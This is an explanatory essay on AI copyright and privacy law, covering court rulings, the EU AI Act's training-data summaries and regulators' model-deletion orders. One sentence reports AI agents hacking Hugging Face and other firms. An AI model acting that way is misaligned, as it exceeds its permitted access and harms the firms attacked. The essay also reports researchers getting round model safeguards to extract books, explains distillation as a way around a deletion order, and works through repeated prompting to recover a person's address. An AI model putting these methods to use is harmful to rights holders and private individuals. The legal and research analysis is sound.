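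Operators of hosted models don't usually give outsiders all these probabilities, so researchers have to ask for the text and check the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, published in January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and two colleagues tested four hosted models from 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and kept asking it to continue until it stopped or refused. They then measured what share of the book the model had reproduced in long, nearly verbatim blocks.

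| Hosted model | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered | Did the researchers have to get round its safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, with far more attempts |

The low score for GPT-4.1 does not prove that its weights hold little of the book, because the model eventually refused to continue. To an outside tester, a model that has not memorised a text can look much the same as one whose operator blocks it from reproducing that text. Extraction can therefore show that a copy exists, but a failed extraction is much weaker evidence that there is none. Only the developer, or someone a court gives access to the weights, can determine whether they contain the text.

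### Do London and Munich disagree?

The London and Munich rulings differ mostly because of their facts. Smith ruled on a model that nobody had shown to contain Getty's photographs, and Getty did not base its case on memorisation. The Munich judges had recognisable songs as evidence. If GEMA had sued over Suno's model in London, Smith's comparison with the memory chip suggests that weights holding a song could be an infringing copy. The Munich judges would have had nothing from which to infer a copy in the weights if Getty had sued there without extracted photographs.

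An early version of Stable Diffusion had about 4 gigabytes of weights and learned from more than 2 billion images. That is less than 2 bytes per image, so it cannot have stored more than a tiny fraction of them. It did store some, however. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images from the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data, and found about a hundred near-copies of training images. A photograph that appeared only once in the data was very unlikely to be among them.

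Some disagreement about the law remains. The Munich judges count a work as copied if the model is likely enough to reproduce it, but English appeal judges may not accept that a song the model reproduces once in 176 attempts is in the weights. The law firm Simmons & Simmons says British and EU courts may be taking different approaches, but adds that results may depend heavily on the particular model.

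The contrast over foreign training is smaller than it looks, because since 2011 English judges have also been able to apply American copyright law to defendants based in Britain. The UK Supreme Court allowed this in a case about a man in England who had sold replica *Star Wars* Stormtrooper helmets to Americans. Getty could have tried this against Stability, but it sued over the American training in the United States instead, first in Delaware and then, from 2025, in California.

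### Like Company v. Google

The Munich judges refused to ask the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance because they thought EU law was clear enough, but a court in Budapest had already asked. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice before it rules, recommended that it decide about chatbot answers and leave training aside (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

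The Like Company dispute concerns a July 2023 article on one of the company's Hungarian news sites, which reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Gemini described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. None of these details were in the article, and they are inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

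Like Company relies on an EU right that lets press publishers control how internet services use their publications online, rather than on copyright. It says that Google infringed this right both in training Gemini and in answering users.

#### Training

Szpunar considers the training questions hypothetical because nothing showed that Like Company's articles were in Gemini's training data. In any case, he does not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication. Like Company could quote Gemini's response to a user but had no access to the data Google used to train the model.

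He answered the questions anyway, for completeness. In his view, training on protected works involves copying them, but the text and data mining exception generally permits it. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a Google-funded study by Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), argues more permissively that training as such is not reproduction because it encodes statistical patterns. Developers have to respect owners' opt-outs and meet the exception's other conditions only if training legally counts as copying.

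One condition is lawful access. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, a developer may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or break technical locks. Suno's copying from YouTube would fail this condition, as it did in Munich, and Anthropic's downloads from LibGen would also fail it.

The other is the opt-out, which for online material has to be machine-readable. The Advocate General accepts robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers should not access, and Google's setting for sites that do not want their content used to train Gemini. Even a sentence in the terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it, so what counts as an opt-out depends on the state of the technology. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled against Robert Kneschke, a photographer who had sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures. The picture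 agency's terms prohibited automated access, but the court was not persuaded that machines could have read such a sentence when LAION made its copy in 2021, although a crawler built on a current language model could do so easily.

The Advocate General points to the training data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires from developers of large models as a way for rights holders to check whether a developer has respected their opt-out.

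#### Training abroad and the trained model

The same part of the opinion addresses two issues that also arise in the Munich cases: whether EU copyright can protect owners against training outside the Union, and whether a trained model is itself a copy. Szpunar cautioned that some of his views on the hypothetical matters were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases. His questions at the March hearing had already drawn criticism. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Guadamuz (2026) found one line of questioning particularly problematic because it threatened the usual separation between a model's inputs and outputs.

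If the judges accept that the training questions are inadmissible, they need not decide either issue. The Munich appeals would then go ahead without guidance from the EU Court of Justice on whether model weights can be a copy, the point both GEMA judgments depend on most.

#### Answers that replace the article

Gemini usually relies on retrieval to answer questions about the news, so it doesn't matter whether the article was in the training data. The Advocate General considers retrieval an online use and takes the view that applying the publishers' right to it respects the principle of territoriality.

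The right protects the way an article is written, not the facts it reports. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes two ways a chatbot can infringe it: through unlawful access, for instance by getting round a paywall, or through an answer that reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. A paraphrased answer can still infringe. If infringing answers appear systematically, the provider also makes the article available to the public.

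Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly agree to this use. Szpunar rejected the argument. He would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if the copying is part of its business model or if it fails to take credible measures against it. He did not specify the measures. Cornelißen suggests limiting the length of copied passages and automatically comparing them with the source.

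The opinion would leave Google free to train, subject to the opt-out, though Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented it as bad news for the company. Google would also probably win the claim over the dolphin article, because an answer full of invented details copies little of the article's wording. A fabricated summary under the publisher's name may hurt it more than an accurate one, but copyright and its related rights were not designed for that harm.

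Publishers also have fewer tools for staying out of chatbot answers than for objecting to training. Cornelißen writes that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against training, but that the signal doesn't cover retrieval.

The opinion does not bind the court, although the judges often follow such advice. They began deliberating in November and had set no date for a ruling. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation. The judgment will bind other national courts that face the same question, including those in Germany but not those in Britain. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals sell AI as a service, without settling whether creators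 consent or get paid (*Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*).

### What gave each court a hold

| Case | Training abroad | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty v. Stability AI | Claim dropped for lack of evidence of training in Britain | Not an infringing copy; under appeal | Copyright claim dropped after Stability blocked the prompts |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (under appeal) | Not decided | Contain the lyrics | OpenAI responsible |
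| GEMA v. Suno (not final when delivered) | Infringes American law | Contain the songs | Suno responsible |
| Like Company v. Google (opinion only) | Question hypothetical | Question hypothetical | Can infringe if they replace the article or rest on unlawful access |

The courts were in the strongest position to rule on outputs, because the plaintiffs could collect the evidence themselves, the users were in the country, and the judges knew the applicable law. A developer can avoid liability for outputs by leaving the market or filtering the results, but not by moving its computers to another country.

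A European court's power over model weights depends on where the weights are and what they contain. Suno's weights were in Germany. If Suno had kept them in Virginia and sent only the finished songs to German users, GEMA would have lost its simplest argument for applying German law to the weights. A plaintiff also has to extract its own work from the model as evidence, and the Harry Potter figures suggest that famous works are much easier to extract than obscure ones.

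Only the Munich court could rule on training, and only because a special rule for collecting societies allowed it to hear the claim. Getty had no claim under British law over the training in the United States, although Stability is a British company. If the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's reading of "infringing copy", foreign training will matter in Britain once someone brings the weights into the country.

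A developer that publishes its model's weights makes them available in every country, so it can't avoid German law by keeping its servers elsewhere. Under the Munich court's reasoning, anyone in Germany who downloads Llama 3.1 70B copies a good part of the first Harry Potter novel, and Meta is an obvious defendant. But a judgment against Meta would not affect copies already downloaded, just as the prompt blocking that ended Getty's output claim did not stop people who ran Stable Diffusion on their own computers.

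## The EU AI Act's rules on training data

Getty found no evidence that Stability AI had trained its model in Britain, and Like Company could not see whether its articles were in Gemini's training data. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has rules relevant to both problems. Article 53 covers providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and it applies to companies based outside the EU once they offer their models there.

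As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Music isn't on that list, so Suno's music model may fall outside the rules altogether.

### Article 53 and the code of practice

Providers have to keep technical documentation for the authorities and explain the model to companies that build on it. They also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for detecting and respecting opt-outs from the text and data mining exception. They can keep this policy confidential, but they have to publish a summary of the content they trained on. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's note *EU AI Act* (2025), but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

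A provider can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. In its copyright chapter, which adds detail where the Act is vague, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls or other technical locks when they crawl the web, to skip sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright, and to follow robots.txt and other widely used opt-out signals. Ripping songs from YouTube, as Suno did, would break the code. These promises cover a signatory's own crawlers but not collections that someone else has already put together, and Anthropic got its pirated books from roughly that kind of collection.

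The chapter also requires signatories to take technical steps against infringing outputs, forbid infringing uses in their terms, and name a contact for complaints. For an open-weight model, a warning in the documentation replaces the ban in the terms, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can ignore the warning.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, arguing that it went beyond the Act. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to Maynard, who keeps a dataset of training-content summaries, xAI writes in its summary for Grok 4.5 that it honours opt-out signals directly instead. A company that refuses the code must still comply with Article 53, but has to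 show compliance in some other way.

### What a copyright owner can learn from the summary

Every provider must fill in the same form, set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

| Field | What the provider has to state | What an owner can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Names, versions, EU release date, any model it builds on | Which model to test and whom to write to |
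| Size | One of three ranges for each type of data | Almost nothing |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the rest | Whether a well-known large collection was used |
| Licensed datasets | Yes or no, and the type of data | That somebody got paid |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already publicly known | Usually just the type of content |
| Crawled websites | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, top 10% of domains by volume | Whether the provider copied from a major site |
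| User data | Whether it used chats or data from its other services, and which services | Whether posts on the provider's own platform may be included |
| Synthetic data | Models that generated it | Whether one model learned from another |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books | That such a source exists |
| Opt-outs and illegal content | Measures taken | Which opt-out signals to use |

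The form's size ranges are very wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one dataset in it can be 10,000 times the size of another. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by Open Future, a think tank whose blueprint shaped parts of the form, criticizes the Commission for accepting these ranges instead of precise figures.

A provider has to name a public dataset only if the dataset makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type the provider used. In Meta's paper on the first Llama model, the books collection, which included the pirated Books3, came to 85 gigabytes out of about 4.7 terabytes, or less than 2%. Under the EU's form, Meta could have described Books3 in general terms without naming it, even though that dataset led authors to sue the company.

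The list of domains is the most useful field for a copyright owner, though small sites will rarely appear on it. A provider lists the 10% of crawled domains that supplied the most content, so one that crawled 5 million domains lists 500,000. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Because a few sites are huge, the list may well account for most of the text and still leave out nearly every photographer's portfolio. A large site's entry is little evidence that a particular work was used. For example, the songwriters of "Forever Young" would see "youtube.com" and still not know whether the provider had taken their song.

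The list also covers only what the provider crawled itself or had others crawl on its behalf, so a company can avoid it by using public datasets. Common Crawl, a free archive of much of the web, counts as one, and a company that trains on it gives only the dataset's name and a link, not the domains. A site owner could search the archive for their own site if the company says which of its many versions it used.

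The summary doesn't have to cover material that a model retrieves while answering, or mention individual works. The Commission reasons that a "summary" cannot require a mention of each work and that such details could reveal trade secrets. It recommends, but doesn't require, that providers tell owners on request whether they scraped a domain missing from the list. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, checks whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but not whether the provider used a given work.

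### Training outside Europe

Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, extends the copyright duty to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider trained it. The stated reason is to prevent companies from gaining a competitive advantage in Europe by following laxer copyright rules elsewhere.

There is a serious argument that applying the Act's copyright duty to training outside the EU stretches the territorial limits of copyright law. A provider that trains in Virginia copies nothing in Europe, so a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright" seems to require nothing of that training. Only a recital extends the duty abroad, and a recital can help judges interpret a law but cannot add an obligation that the articles don't contain.

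Defenders can answer that Article 53 sets conditions for selling a product, as the EU does when it bans goods made with forced labour, wherever they are produced. A developer can avoid the conditions by staying out of the European market. Defenders can also note that the article specifically mentions opt-outs. That clause would achieve very little if it exempted foreign training, because most of the largest providers train outside the EU.

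The product argument is convincing for the summary, which resembles the information on a food label. It is weaker for the copyright policy, because the policy governs how a company behaves abroad. The EU Court of Justice hasn't settled the question, and in his opinion in the Like Company case, Szpunar treated training abroad as hypothetical. A breach also has narrower consequences than the objection implies. The Commission can fine a provider, but the Act doesn't make copying in Virginia an infringement or give the songwriter a claim for damages.

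The American government has taken the opposite position. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the department told the New York court hearing the publishers' cases that OpenAI's training is fair use and that rules hindering the American AI industry threaten national security. Even if OpenAI wins in New York, it may still have to show the Commission that the same training respected European opt-outs.

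### Open weights and modified models

Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to write the technical documentation or give information to companies that build on the model, unless the model poses a systemic risk. They still have both duties that concern training data, the copyright policy and the summary. These duties suit open-weight models fairly well because they apply before and at release, when the provider can still change the data. The summary also remains accurate for every copy of the original model. Meta's Llama licence probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, since it requires the largest companies to ask for permission.

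People who modify a model can become providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider then has to name the base model and summarise only the data it added. SpeakLeash, a Polish open project, did this for Bielik, which it built on a Mistral model. Most fine-tuning takes far less computation than that. Someone who teaches a downloaded music model to imitate Alphaville with a few songs, for example, does not have to provide a summary, although copyright law still applies to the songs.

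### Who has complied

In December 2025, four months after the duty began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models without a meaningful summary. Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026 and found five documents. The only one from a leading lab was a sparse Microsoft file that wasn't labelled a public summary. Enforcement began on 2 August. Five days later the AI Accountability Lab, the researchers' group at Trinity College Dublin, reported 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab thinks should have one but don't, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Veo 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

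The group grades each summary with 242 small questions, weighted by importance, and gives it two scores. The transparency score reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score reflects whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias (France) | A+ | A+ |
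| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek (China) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Graders can tell whether a company has filled in a field, but not whether the answer is true. They also count the form's optional fields as required, so a C is not proof of a breach. Disclosure was also easier for the top scorers. Pleias, for example, trains on public domain and openly licensed text, so it has little to fear from disclosure. The missing domain lists are more serious, because the form explicitly asks for them. As of August, the group had not found any provider that named the websites it crawled. Reddit is suing Anthropic for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Reddit could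 not have learned of any such scraping from Anthropic's summary.

Enforcement seems to have reached developers abroad. In August, the group could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. By December, there were also documents from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, though they received poor grades.

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require changes to the model or its withdrawal. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as an escalating sequence. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

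So far the Commission has used the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. The requests covered copyright compliance and security, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, named no companies (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The first penalties may be unrelated to training data. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month over AI agents that had hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face and three other firms.

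Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have extra time, until August 2027, to publish a summary of their training data. They may leave gaps in it if they can no longer retrieve the information.

### California's version, and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. It applies to systems released since January 2022 and available to Californians, wherever the developer is. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the data was collected. The law makes no general exception for small companies or open-weight models.

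On paper, California requires more information about ownership and licences than the EU does. But its law does not require a standard form or a list of domains. It also has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it by suing under its general law on unfair competition. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad categories such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, so an illustrator would learn little from it.

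xAI sued on 29 December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company argues that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that even a partial list of sources would show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, on which the constitution allows more regulation, and that xAI hasn't identified any specific secret it would have to reveal.

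Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that he did not declare the law constitutional. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

Allowing vaguer summaries makes the law easier for the state to defend but less useful to artists. A law that required a searchable list of works would help artists far more, but it would also give xAI a much better trade-secret argument. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting transparency, argues that companies now have a monopoly on information about systems that shape public life. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, is less hopeful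 about disclosure laws in general, which it compares to nutrition labels designed with little regard for research on what makes a label work.

### Presuming that a work was used

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution that favours a rebuttable presumption of use. If a developer had not met its transparency duties, a court would assume that it had used a copyrighted work until the developer proved otherwise.

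A French bill by Senator Laure Darcos has a single article, which would apply in civil disputes as soon as some clue from the development, deployment or outputs of a model or system makes it plausible that the provider used a protected work (Le Fil IA, *IA et droit d'auteur*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026 (Satellifacts, *PPL IA et droit d'auteur*, 2026). On 18 November a committee of the National Assembly adopted a compromise amendment (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The next day the Assembly ran out of time before it reached the bill (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

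Opponents say that the bill requires proof of a negative, which is impossible, and that it would lead to many more lawsuits and hurt French AI companies, an argument Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) makes at length. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, opposes it on grounds of technological sovereignty and prefers a tax. Industry groups also warn that some models could become unavailable in France, though Boero (2026) notes in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* that the groups don't name any.

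The claim about proof is only partly right. A developer with good records can search its training data, as the New York Times's lawyers searched OpenAI's, though the search is harder for a song lyric that hundreds of sites have copied. The French text covers providers of systems as well as models, so a start-up that builds its product on somebody else's open-weight model would have to answer for data it has never seen and would find almost impossible to search.

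The French version could also discourage disclosure. If a domain in a public summary counts as a clue, a provider that publishes a full list of domains invites more lawsuits than one that publishes a vague paragraph. The Parliament's version avoids this because it penalises only providers that fail to disclose.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, defends the EU's present opt-out against both a presumption and compulsory licensing. Its main argument is that copyright still protects owners at the output stage, so the training stage is not necessarily the best place to protect them. Output-stage protection helps GEMA, whose songs a model reproduced almost intact. It is less help to an author like Richard Kadrey, whose novel Llama had barely memorised, but who may still object that Meta took it.

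A presumption that a work was used would also leave the developer two defences. The text and data mining exception may cover the use, and the copying may have happened in another country. An English judge who presumed that Stability AI had trained on Getty's photographs would still have had to decide where the copying took place.

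## Privacy orders against Everalbum, Clearview AI and ChatGPT

Anthropic had to destroy its pirated books but kept its models. Privacy regulators have sometimes made companies destroy their models as well. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has done so through settlements. In Europe, national regulators enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a legal basis for using personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. It also lets people demand that a company correct or erase their data. Regulators disagree about how these rights apply to model weights.

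### Everalbum and the model deletion order

In 2015 the California company Everalbum launched Ever, an app for storing photos. In 2017 it added a feature that used face recognition to group pictures by the people in them. According to the FTC's complaint, it switched the feature on automatically, with no way to turn it off, for everyone outside the European Union and three US states. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite a promise to delete them. It extracted millions of faces from users' pictures and used them to develop a face recognition system, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

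The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos from closed accounts and any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2021). It also had to delete face embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to compare faces (World Privacy Forum, *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*). Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and complained that the FTC had previously let offenders keep such technology.

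*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, dates this remedy to 2019, although the Foundation thought the Everalbum order was the first of its kind. That year, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook profiles, to delete the algorithms it had derived from them. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt, so Everalbum was probably the first operating business ordered to delete a model.

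The words "in whole or in part" make the order unusually broad. It covers any weights the company built using the photos, even if nobody could still recover a user's face from them. A London court rejected a similar argument by Getty about Stable Diffusion.

The FTC later used the remedy against larger companies. In March 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms built from data that its diet app Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' consent. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled over face recognition cameras meant to spot shoplifters. Staff had followed, searched or accused customers whom the system wrongly matched. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for security for five years and to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them.

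*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* objects that regulators now use the remedy against models whose use causes harm, as well as models built from unlawful data, and concludes that it is often inappropriate. Rite Aid is a good example, because the harm came from false matches and how staff responded to them, which the five-year ban addressed more directly than deletion did.

The legal basis for the remedy is also untested. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that the FTC can often get terms in a settlement that it might not get from a court. A company that settles also gives up the chance to challenge those terms.

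Under the Trump administration the FTC has become more reluctant to order deletion. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms "the more extreme measures", though still available, according to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026). A recent $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data required no deletion. The FTC's final *Decision and Order* against General Motors, from January 2026, does require the company to delete data on how and where its customers drove. The deletion clause covers data that algorithms derived from the driving records, but it does not mention models, and GM may keep data it needs for research and product development.

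On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition. The settlement required neither payment nor deletion. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of anything, but the company then deleted the 3 million photos it had held for almost twelve years, along with the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them.

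### How anyone checks that a model is gone

The regulator mostly relies on the company's own statement that it has complied. Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models. GM has to send the FTC a written statement within 180 days. Under the order, data counts as deleted once nobody can retrieve it "in the normal course of business", a weaker condition than physical destruction. Everalbum had to file a compliance report after a year, and the FTC promised to publish it, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

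These statements have some force because breaking an FTC order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation. But someone has to discover the breach first, and an engineer can copy a model file in minutes. Even an inspector with full access to a company's servers could confirm only that the model was not on the servers they searched.

Before deleting a model, a company can also use it to label a fresh set of photos and then train a new model on the labels, a technique called distillation. The new model would get much of its skill from the Ever app's photos without being trained on them directly. The "in part" wording probably covers this, but an outsider would have trouble detecting it. Researchers can test whether a particular record was in a model's training data by checking whether the model handles it with unusual confidence. These membership tests require access to the model and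 the original records, and they yield probabilities. The need for the original records is a problem for a regulator that has just ordered the company to delete them.

Paravision said in 2021 that its current model, released the previous September, used no data from Ever users. If so, the company lost an outdated product under the order. Customers who had installed an older version on their own machines were a separate problem, since the order bound Everalbum and people acting together with it. The order against GM deals with the equivalent problem for data. GM has to ask the companies that received driving data to delete it, and may not share more with them until they confirm that they received the request, though they don't have to confirm that they complied.

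### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, uses crawlers to collect pictures of faces from the public internet. It turns each face into an embedding, which it stores with the picture and a link to the source. When a police officer uploads a photo of an unknown person, the system returns the closest matches with their links.

Clearview therefore needs its collected photos for every search, whereas a chatbot can run without its training data. Without the photos, Clearview's face-matching program would have nothing to match against. The company has told the British courts that a data deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

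European regulators have ordered deletion repeatedly, along with fines.

| Regulator | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, March 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| United Kingdom, May 2022 | £7.5 million | Still in the courts |
| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France, October 2022 | €20 million | Another €5.2 million in 2023 for failure to comply |
| Netherlands, September 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued |

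Clearview refused to pay the French fine, according to Newsio's *US surveillance and facial recognition firm Clearview AI wins GDPR appeal* (2023). The company says that it has no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. American courts don't have to enforce these fines or the Munich order against Suno. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, hoping that executives who travel to Europe would take prosecution more seriously than fines.

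Clearview's co-founder Hoan Ton-That has also raised a practical objection to the deletion orders. He argues that nobody can tell from a public photo whether the person in it lives in France, so the company cannot delete French residents' data as a group. This is a fair description of the database, although Clearview built it that way and still collects the pictures. Deleting one person's data on request is easier. In 2021 Hamburg's data protection regulator ordered Clearview to delete the embedding of one man, Matthias Marx, who had sent the company his photo to find out what it held.

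Regulators have had more success against Clearview's users. Newsio reports that Sweden fined its own police more than $300,000 in 2021 for using the service. This fine was easier to enforce than one against Clearview because the police had an address in Sweden and paid from a Swedish budget.

#### The British case

The British privacy regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview for scraping images of UK residents and ordered it to stop and to delete them, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). British data protection law, like the GDPR, applies to a foreign company if it monitors the behaviour of people in the country. In October 2023 a tribunal overturned the fine. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains that Clearview at the time served only police and security agencies outside Britain and the EU, and their contractors, and that the tribunal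 held this work fell outside the law.

The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 6 October 2025. It held that Clearview itself monitors behaviour, because it gathers and sorts pictures of people drinking, smoking or attending sports events so that others can later identify and analyse those people (Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*). It also rejected the idea that a private company shares the immunity of the governments it sells to, because immunity covers state agents who exercise sovereign authority and selling searches is a commercial activity (5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*).

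Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case over three days from 19 October 2026. According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), the judges have to decide whether Clearview monitors behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether service to foreign states takes that work outside the law. The charity Privacy International, which supports the regulator, told the court that the appeal must fail if Clearview does the monitoring itself. If the appeal fails, the First-tier Tribunal would still have to decide whether Clearview broke the law. The regulator imposed the fine in May 2022.

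In the United States, Clearview faced a class action under an Illinois law that lets people sue over the use of their biometric data. The company could not afford large damages, so the lawyers negotiated a 23% stake in it for the class members. A federal appeals court threw out the deal in July 2026, according to Bilyk (2026), *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*.

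### Do weights contain personal data?

Clearview's database plainly holds personal data, but it is less clear whether a language model's weights do. If they do, storing the model, selling it or letting people download it all need a legal basis under the GDPR, and a person can ask for their data to be erased from the model itself. If they don't, the GDPR still applies to the training and to what users type and receive, but not to the weights.

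In July 2024 Hamburg's regulator took the second view. It argued that a model splits text, including names, into tokens and learns numerical relationships between them, so it keeps no record of any individual. Researchers can sometimes extract personal details with special attacks, but the regulator did not think this proved that the model stored them in the legal sense. A person could therefore demand correction of an answer, but not of the weights. Unlawful training would still be an offence, but it would not make later use of the model unlawful.

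The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national regulators coordinate, answered the same question that December at Ireland's request. Its Opinion 28/2024 rejects any general rule. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it, or extract their data from it through queries. The regulator must consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use, and the developer must document why the risk is insignificant.

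"Very unlikely" has to be judged over many attempts. Suppose a model returns a woman's home address once in a thousand tries. A stalker who runs a thousand automated prompts has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999^1000), though he may not recognise the right address among the wrong ones. Those prompts would cost a few cents, so running them is surely a means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

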